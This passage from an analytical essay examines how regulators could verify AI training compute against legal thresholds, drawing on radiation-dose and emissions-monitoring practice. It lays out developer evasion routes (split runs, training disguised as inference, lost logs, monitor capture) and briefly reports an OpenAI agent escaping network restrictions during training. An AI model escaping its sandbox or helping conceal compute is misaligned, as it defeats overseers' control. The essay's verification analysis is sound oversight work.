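The same measurements can also fit more than one workload. Suppose the readings from one server are consistent with either 100 units of job A or 200 units of job B, and those from another server with either 200 units of A or 100 of B. A developer that ran 200 units on each server could declare 100 units of the other job on each and hide half of its work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests rejecting such inefficient combinations, because an honest operator would have little reason to put each job on the server less suited to it.

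The remaining version compares each chip's pattern of power use or data traffic with the pattern expected from the declared job. It would fail if a developer could run a job in fewer chip-hours while keeping the same pattern, and nobody has established whether that is possible.

### Adding up the residuals

A developer can split a training run across several sites, so the investigator has to add up the sites' residuals. In this invented example, all the chips are H100s, the period is 90 days and the capacities are based on the 16-bit peak rate.

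| Site | Chips | Capacity (FLOP) | Share checked | Residual (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 7.7 × 10^26 | 99% | 7.7 × 10^24 |
| B | 40,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 97% | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| C | 10,000 | 7.7 × 10^25 | 90% | 7.7 × 10^24 |
| Total | 150,000 | 1.15 × 10^27 | 97.9% | 2.5 × 10^25 |

Each site passes when assessed alone because its residual is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Added together, the residuals could include a training run two and a half times as large as that threshold. The smallest site adds as much to the combined residual as the largest because inspectors checked a smaller share of its work.

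Residuals from successive periods add up in the same way. A regulator that reset its tally to zero every 90 days could miss a six-month run.

Undeclared sites are another source of compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a developer could combine a small violation at known sites with another at hidden ones. It suggests setting the limit for each below the overall threshold, for example at half of it.

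The sum may overstate the compute available to one training run, since chips at different sites can only train a model together if they exchange enough data. An operator could limit joint training by restricting the connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of perhaps 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow links to everything else. Such a group could still answer users in text, but it could not share updates quickly enough to take part in ordinary large-scale training. A group of 128 H100s could perform at most about 10^24 FLOP at 16-bit precision over 90 days, a tenth of the EU threshold.

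Inspectors could check these limits with cameras and visits, without reading any code. Recomputation would not matter, because the argument does not depend on what the operator declares. However, the limits might be too strict for services that handle images or video, and better distributed training methods could defeat them.

### Whose chip-hours they were

An investigator who knows exactly how much work a site did must still find out which company did it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. In 2026 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025, then added SpaceX and CoreWeave.

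CoreWeave therefore has both developers as customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic, a competitor of Google DeepMind, so Google's chip inventory is larger than what Google DeepMind could have used.

Allocation logs can resolve much of the uncertainty about how to divide a site's total. To estimate one developer's use, the cloud company can identify the chip-hours it sold to other customers, and the investigator can subtract them from the site's total without asking what those customers did. The subtraction is valid only if those accounts belong to other companies. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could be required to identify customers with access to large amounts of compute, much as banks must identify theirs under anti-money-laundering rules.

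Sites with one main tenant need the same care. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana had the computing capacity of 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and presumes that Anthropic was its sole or predominant user. If another customer had used just 2% of that capacity for 90 days, that customer could have used it for at most 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the 8-bit peak rate.

When a developer uses several cloud companies, none of them knows its total compute use. A regulator would have to collect figures from all of them, because outside estimates are far too rough to use instead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The upper end exceeds the central estimate by 450,000 chips, more than four times the number at the 100,000-chip site.

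Amazon, Google and Microsoft run other companies' models on their own machines and sell access to those models. Whether to count this computing as the developer's is debatable, and Epoch AI reports that the choice may change its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10% to 25%. The developer may not be able to switch those chips to research, in which case an investigator applying a training threshold could leave them out, provided the cloud company confirms that it controls them.

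If undeclared training is discovered, either the cloud company or its customer may be to blame. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a duty to report violations, reasoning that a cloud company would normally notice one before an international inspector did. Failure to report could then suggest that the company was involved.

### Which work counts towards a model

Even a complete account of one developer's compute use does not give a figure for one model. Erben and colleagues explain that the AI Act counts compute used for activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's guidelines include the initial training, the generation of synthetic data and later fine-tuning. Compute used to answer users' questions with the finished model does not count.

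Generating synthetic data and answering users are physically almost the same, because in both cases a trained model produces text. A log that records only "inference", the usual term for running a model, does not show whether the text went to a customer or into the training data for the next model. If a developer later trains a model on answers it produced for customers, it is hard to say whether the computing used to produce those answers should now count toward the new model's training.

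Reinforcement learning makes training and inference even harder to separate. The model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, although its purpose is training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the initial phase. If a model's total were 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, leaving out 20% would reduce the figure to 9.6 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold.

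Cluster measurements are unlikely to settle such cases. A developer could disguise training as inference, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that slowing the training by 20% might be enough. That report proposes giving inspectors temporary access to the code while they use the site's own instruments to record the pattern of approved work. They could later look for departures from that pattern. But if the approved work is inference, the pattern would not show what the developer did with the generated text.

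The law can also count the same operation towards several models. Developers often make a smaller model by training it on a larger model's outputs (distillation) or by storing the larger model's parameters with fewer bits (quantisation). Under the Commission's guidelines, the original model's compute counts towards these versions too (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

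A model's legal total includes the training of the model it was derived from, so adding the totals of related models counts the same computation more than once. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and derives three smaller versions from it, each with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of work. The chips performed 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but the four legal totals add up to 3.3 × 10^26 because each includes the original training. An investigator who subtracted the legal totals from the site's capacity would account for 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP that never took place, enough to conceal two runs above the California threshold. The correct figure to subtract is the work the chips did at that site during that period.

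The legal total may also include work that the site's records cannot show. If the developer trained the original model two years earlier in another country, the site's chips would have run only briefly, to produce the smaller version.

### Placing a run in time and space

A similar problem arises in dose reconstruction when an area monitor's reading has to be assigned to a person. The US compensation programme solves it by establishing where each worker was and when. This can be difficult, but a worker is in only one place at a time. If an access log shows that someone was in the office from nine to eleven, that person received no dose at the bench during those hours, and a worker's hours across all locations cannot exceed the length of the shift.

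Unlike a worker, a training run can be at several sites at once, using thousands of chips, so finding it at one site does not rule out its presence at another. It can also stop, move to a different cloud company and continue from a saved copy, and that copy can become the starting point for several models. A dose record always belongs to one person because workers do not divide or merge.

The firmest constraint in compute accounting is that two jobs cannot use the same chip-hour. Because this constraint applies to chips, investigators can build a reliable account of a site's compute use more easily than of a training run's, although the law concerns the run.

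Purpose also matters less for radiation. A worker's medical scans don't count towards the limit, but they leave a separate record that people are unlikely to confuse with workplace exposure. With AI chips, the same machine can do both counted and excluded work within the same minute.

New hardware could measure compute by training run instead of by site. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. The processors would combine their reports to support a statement such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP", without revealing the exact number. This would be much closer than a cluster meter to a radiation badge for the model. Engineers would first have to solve several technical problems that the paper describes, and the devices could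 not help with past runs on ordinary chips.

### What records could show about a pause in training

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped the run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The pause ended on 1 October. Could an outsider have confirmed the pause from fixed records?

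The investigator would first need the right dates. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision to halt development came hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September. The affected run had apparently stopped earlier. Anyone who expected all training to end on 20 September could mistake several days of permitted work for a breach.

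The pause did not require idle chips, since OpenAI could keep training less capable models and serving users without tools. If the chips had gone idle, the evidence would be strong, because 100,000 H100s draw about 99 MW when training a language model and 23 MW when idle, based on server measurements from Brookhaven. An investigator would still have to rule out unmetered backup generators.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold at that point, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. A developer with expensive chips sitting idle has good reason to use them for this smaller work, so the site's power use might hardly change, whether or not the developer kept to the pause.

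Compute accounting would not settle whether the pause was breached either. The capacity that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI at the end of 2025 could deliver about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP at the 8-bit peak rate in the six days from 25 September to 1 October. Ruling out even a run as large as 10^26 FLOP would require checked uses to account for about 94% of that total. A breach could be far smaller, because the pause applied to any training of the models concerned.

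Allocation logs would be more useful because they could show when each job stopped, whether it restarted before 1 October and which jobs took over its chips. The investigator would need logs from every cloud company that OpenAI used. Someone would also have to establish which jobs involved the most capable models, since a job's name may not show this.

The best additional evidence would come from the training runs. If the last version of a model saved before the pause is identical to the version from which training resumed, the developer did not use the pause to advance that run. The developer could still have trained a separate copy, and to detect this the investigator would have to check the logs again to see what the other chips were doing.

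## Who pays for a pessimistic estimate, and what if the record is missing by choice

Fixed records help only if they survive, and sometimes the party that would suffer from a high estimate is the one that keeps them.

In the US compensation programme for nuclear weapons workers, a high dose estimate helps the claimant, and the government pays the compensation. Claimants can gain when a missing record leads to pessimistic assumptions, but they seldom control the records, because the weapons sites and government agencies hold them. Many of the gaps also date from long before the programme existed, so nobody could have created them to win a claim.

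A high recorded dose can limit the work available to someone who still works with radiation. According to the Health and Safety Executive, a British employee who exceeds a dose limit may receive only a share of that limit for the rest of the year, in proportion to the time left. If a monthly badge shows an overexposure in March, the worker can receive at most 9/12 of 20 mSv, or 15 mSv, from April to December. The worker and employer may therefore both prefer a low reading, although the worker also has a reason to want an accurate one because they bear the health risk.

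For an AI developer, a high estimate brings legal duties. Unlike the claimant, the developer holds most of the records and could get rid of them. The duties exist largely to protect other people, so the developer, unlike the worker, is not the main party at risk if the figure is wrong.

### Shielded dosimeters at Fukushima Daiichi

Radiation workers have tampered with their own dose readings, sometimes on orders. After the 2011 tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan, workers there wore an alarm dosimeter, which shows the dose as it builds up, and a badge that gives a monthly total. TEPCO, the plant's operator, reported in *Results of investigation on inappropriate APD usage during restoration work* (2012) that a subcontractor's supervisor told workers on 1 December 2011 to shield their alarm dosimeters. Five of the nine who worked that day did.

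The motive was Japan's dose limit, which requires workers to leave the job once they reach it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Japan investigating if Fukushima workers hid radiation exposure* (2012) explained. The supervisor warned that otherwise "exposure will max out and we cannot work", according to Common Dreams (2012), citing the newspaper Asahi Shimbun. Three of the twelve workers who originally received the instruction refused and lost their places on the team, according to Asahi Shimbun's *Ministry to search for dosimeter shields at Fukushima plant*.

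The practice became public more than seven months later, when workers who had a recording of the meeting spoke to the newspaper. No instrument had exposed it. A test then showed that the shielding had lowered readings by about 30%, and the companies amended the five workers' dose records (Asahi Shimbun's *Lead shields masked radiation readings up to 30%*). At that rate, a reading of 0.7 mSv would mean a dose of 1 mSv.

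Readings can also be missing because a worker left their dosimeter behind. Japan Press Weekly, which is affiliated with the Japanese Communist Party, published a man's testimony that he worked without a dosimeter one day in five to keep his job.

TEPCO's *Countermeasures for Strengthening Radiation Management in Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* describes the operator's response. Staff checked that workers were wearing their alarm dosimeters, sometimes without warning, and TEPCO added a transparent panel to the chest of the protective suits. Anyone who deliberately misused a dosimeter would lose their registration as a worker at the plant. Someone who accidentally lost or forgot one would get only a warning, because TEPCO believed it could estimate the dose from the worker's account.

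TEPCO also began comparing the two instruments for anyone who received more than 5 mSv in a month, and would investigate if the alarm dosimeter read at least 20% below the badge. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW) applied a similar test to past data. Its *Results of the survey on the conduct of radiation exposure dose control* (2012) covers 1,813 pairs of monthly readings, in which the alarm dosimeter averaged 97% of the badge, with a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points. The alarm dosimeter was at least 20% lower in 57 pairs. If the ratios follow a bell curve, ordinary scatter alone would produce about 67 such pairs, so the data show no sign of widespread tampering.

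The ministry investigated 28 pairs that differed by 25% or more and found no further deliberate tampering, though it could not explain every gap. Some workers had kept their badges on after returning their alarm dosimeters, and one had driven to work in a contaminated vehicle. The ministry also questioned 22 workers whose doses were far below those of others in their group. All had plausible explanations, such as operating machinery remotely from a shielded building.

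The monthly comparison would probably have missed the December case too. If that day contributed a twentieth of a worker's monthly dose, a 30% reduction would lower the month's total by only 1.5%. The comparison would also fail if someone interfered with both instruments. TEPCO acknowledged this possibility and planned to use unannounced inspections to detect it.

Workers have less reason to hide a dose if they know another job is waiting. Construction firms could fairly easily move scaffolders and machine operators to ordinary building work, but firms that specialised in nuclear plants had few other jobs to offer. The ministry therefore also called for employers and workers to agree on job security before anyone reached the dose limit.

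### Why a notional value fails for compute

Suppose a regulator adapted Britain's notional dose to compute. If part of a training log were missing, the regulator would enter the same fraction of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP for that part. For a log with half its days missing, it would enter 5 × 10^24 FLOP for those days. The next table applies this rule to an invented training run that lasted 100 days and used 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

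| Missing part of the log | Surviving entries (FLOP) | Notional value (FLOP) | Total entered (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 10^25 | 0 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 50 typical days | 2 × 10^25 | 0.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| The 50 busiest days, with 90% of the compute | 0.4 × 10^25 | 0.5 × 10^25 | 0.9 × 10^25 |
| All 100 days | 0 | 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |

If the developer loses the whole log, the estimated total is exactly 10^25 FLOP. The EU presumption applies only above that figure, so the developer escapes it even if the true total is a hundred times higher. Losing half the log can be enough if the chips did most of their work in that half, because the rule fills gaps according to their length, not how much work the chips did.

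The same flaw matters less for badges, because few workers receive more than the notional 1.7 mSv in a month. Losing a badge therefore raises the recorded dose for almost everyone. With compute, the developers that gain from the rule are the ones the law is meant to identify.

A regulator could instead set the default above the threshold, for example at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would remove the reward for losing a log, but it would also impose the same duties on a start-up with 20 chips as on a developer with 100,000.

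### How US emissions law fills gaps

US air pollution law has a more carefully designed default for missing data. Most fossil-fuel power stations must continuously measure their smokestack emissions, including sulphur dioxide, and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). When a monitor fails, Part 75 of the agency's regulations specifies what the operator must enter for the missing hours.

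The substitute depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability. Availability is the percentage of operating hours with valid data, normally over the last 8,760 operating hours (a year of continuous operation). The table gives the steps for sulphur dioxide from the eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*. Its last column shows an invented example in parts per million (ppm). The plant's readings average 200 ppm just before and after the gap. Over its last 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile is 260 ppm, the 95th is 290 and the maximum is 400. Its fuel could produce at most 2,000 ppm.

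| Availability | Length of gap | Substitute for each missing hour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours before and after | 200 ppm |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile, whichever is higher | 260 ppm |
| 90% to below 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours before and after | 200 ppm |
| 90% to below 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher | 290 ppm |
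| 80% to below 90% | Any | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | 400 ppm |
| Below 80% | Any | Maximum potential concentration | 2,000 ppm |

The operator can lose readings for 438 of the year's 8,760 hours before availability falls below 95%, and for 1,752 before it falls below 80%. The last substitute depends on what the equipment and fuel could produce, not on the plant's past readings or its legal limit. For plants that burn gas, for instance, it comes from the fuel's maximum sulphur content and minimum heating value. The counterpart for compute is a ceiling calculated from chips and time.

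An operator can use lower substitutes if the plant has equipment that removes sulphur dioxide and the operator can show that it was working during the gap. Below 80% availability, the substitute is then the greater of the maximum expected concentration and 1.25 times the highest recent value with the equipment working.

Emissions count towards trading programmes, so overstating them costs the operator money. According to an EPA (2021) analysis of substitute data, this gives operators an incentive to keep gaps short and rare. Between 2015 and 2019, 99.4% of reported hours contained measured data. In a second EPA (2021) analysis, median monitor availability in 2020 was above 99.5% for each of the main measurements. These figures are consistent with the incentive having an effect, but the monitors might have been almost as reliable without it.

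Outdoor air monitoring in the US provides some evidence of what happens without such a penalty. State and local governments use monitors that can typically each miss up to 25% of their required data per quarter, and federal regulators ignore the missing days. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether monitors stopped recording when local governments forecast bad air and issued public alerts. At one monitor in Jersey City, the share of days with data fell by about a third on alert days. Across 1,359 monitors, the paper found clusters that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas.

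EPA officials suggested that agencies might be doing maintenance before a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues replied that such maintenance would have made the monitors miss the peaks. Whatever the reason, ignoring the missing days makes the air look cleaner than it was. Mu and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with readings from monitors within 20 miles, but this worked for only 38.6% of the missing values because the rest had no suitable monitor nearby.

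Even emissions law uses Part 75's approach only in some cases. The eCFR's *Procedures for estimating missing data*, part of the greenhouse gas reporting rules, applies the Part 75 method to plants that already follow it. Other plants fill gaps in their carbon dioxide readings with the "best available estimate", according to the rule's text as reproduced by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher. As with radiation doses, the method depends on what the estimate is for. A national inventory needs figures that are right on average, while a trading programme has to discourage operators from losing data.

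### Making the ceiling the default

When a compute record is missing, the default should be the most compute the chips could have done in the time, at their peak rate in the fastest number format. If the chip inventory is complete, the true figure cannot be higher, so losing a log can never lower the entry, and a developer whose entry would rise has good reason to keep its logs. If Meta had lost every record of Llama 3.1 405B except the chip-hours, the default would be 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly six times the declared figure and above both California's threshold and the EU's.

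A ceiling does less to discourage the largest developers from losing their logs. A power station pays for every extra tonne it reports, but compute duties begin at a threshold and don't grow with the total. A developer that used 10^27 FLOP is already above both thresholds, so a default of 6 × 10^27 would add no duties. For such a developer, the law needs a separate penalty for failing to keep the log. There are precedents for treating missing information as a fault in itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal a procedural violation. According to Avellar and Grunewald, US guidance likewise tells exporters they cannot "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information.

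The main objection is that a high default would unfairly burden honest firms with poor records. Suppose a company owned 500 H100s for a year, trained only small models and kept no usable logs. At the 8-bit rate, its chips could have performed at most 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three times the EU threshold, although its largest model might have taken only 10^23 FLOP. Under the high default, the company would have to evaluate and report on a model that nobody had reason to worry about, and the expense would be much harder for a small firm to bear than for a large one.

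Small tenants of large cloud companies would fare worse if a regulator applied the ceiling for the whole site to them. A tenant that rented 50 of a site's 100,000 H100s for 90 days could have used at most 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP at the 8-bit rate. The ceiling for the whole site is 2,000 times higher. The default must therefore cover only the chips that the tenant could use, so the cloud company has to keep its allocation logs. If it loses them, the tenant should not be penalized.

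Payments could provide another limit. If bank records show that the tenant paid $200,000, and no provider charged less than $1 per chip-hour, the tenant bought at most 200,000 chip-hours. On H100s, that is at most 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 8-bit format, well below the EU threshold. The prices here are invented, and the method would fail if the tenant had free credits or an undisclosed discount.

Rules modelled on Part 75 could soften the default for honest firms. A developer with complete logs for at least 95% of its chip-hours could fill a short gap with its usual utilisation. The substitute would rise in steps to the full ceiling as the logs became less complete. Other evidence, such as proof of the number format, could also justify a lower substitute.

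These percentages, however, would be too lenient for large sites. Over a year, 5% of the capacity of 100,000 H100s is 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the 16-bit peak rate, enough for a hidden run above the California threshold. If the missing records were filled in assuming 40% utilisation, the estimate for that gap would be only 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. A power station's emissions are similar from hour to hour, whereas a developer can choose which job to leave out of the log. The tolerance for missing records should therefore be a fixed number of FLOP, well below the threshold, rather than a percentage of the site's capacity.

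Emissions law is also useful because the substitute figure doesn't depend on why the data are missing. A regulator can rarely prove that someone deleted a log deliberately, and with a default this high, it doesn't have to. However, an honest developer whose storage failed would face the same figure as one that destroyed the evidence.

### Who holds the fixed records

Using the ceiling as the default shifts a developer's incentive from withholding logs to under-reporting chips. Leaving 5,000 chips off the inventory would lower the default, and a pessimistic formula does not protect against false inputs. A developer that owns its data centre controls the inventory, the allocation logs and most of the meters.

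The electricity supplier's meter is probably the easiest independent check. If a developer declares 10,000 H100s, its 1,250 eight-chip servers have a combined rated maximum of 12.75 MW. With the industry's average overhead for cooling and power losses, the site should draw no more than about 20 MW, plus an allowance for networking and storage. A steady reading of 30 MW would need explaining. Here the investigator should use the rated maximum to find the most power the declared chips could need. The meter would miss electricity generated on site, and the developer might have innocent uses for the extra power.

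An independent meter guards against falsified readings, but not against workloads designed to make true readings misleading, like those in the V100 experiments.

Outside operators can also lose their independence. In 2016 China's central government took air quality monitoring stations away from city governments, which had an interest in low readings, and hired and paid six private firms to run them. It scattered each firm's stations across several provinces to prevent close ties with local officials. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that the chance of a city giving its assigned firm other work then rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%.

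After these contracts, the stations reported less pollution, but satellite measurements did not change. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion cancelled 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities concerned. The government could have barred the firms from taking other work in the cities they monitored, but the economists speculate that this might have discouraged firms from bidding. An AI developer's auditor or cloud company could face the same temptation, since the developer may be able to offer it business worth far more than the monitoring contract.

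The satellites were less precise than the stations, but the cities could not influence them. The closest equivalents for compute are the electricity supplier's readings, chip makers' sales records and satellite images of the site. They are useful because a developer would need the help of several unrelated organisations to make them all agree with a false declaration.

Employees are another source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but notes that their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. At Fukushima, workers revealed the December case, while TEPCO found no similar cases when it surveyed its employees and the contractors' team leaders. The survey is weak evidence that there were no others, because a supervisor had given the instruction to shield the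 dosimeters, and TEPCO did not survey the ordinary workers who would have received such orders.

Outside custody would also protect the detailed logs, which none of these sources can replace. Every day, a developer could send an independent body copies encrypted so that neither side could open them alone. A cheaper version would send only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the log that would change if anyone edited the log. In a dispute, the developer would produce the log and the body would check it against the code.

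Both methods would commit the developer to a record before the developer knew whether a regulator would ask for one. If the developer later deleted a log, its fingerprint would remain, so the developer could not claim that the log had never existed. But the fingerprint could not restore the log, and neither method shows that the entries were true when the developer wrote them.
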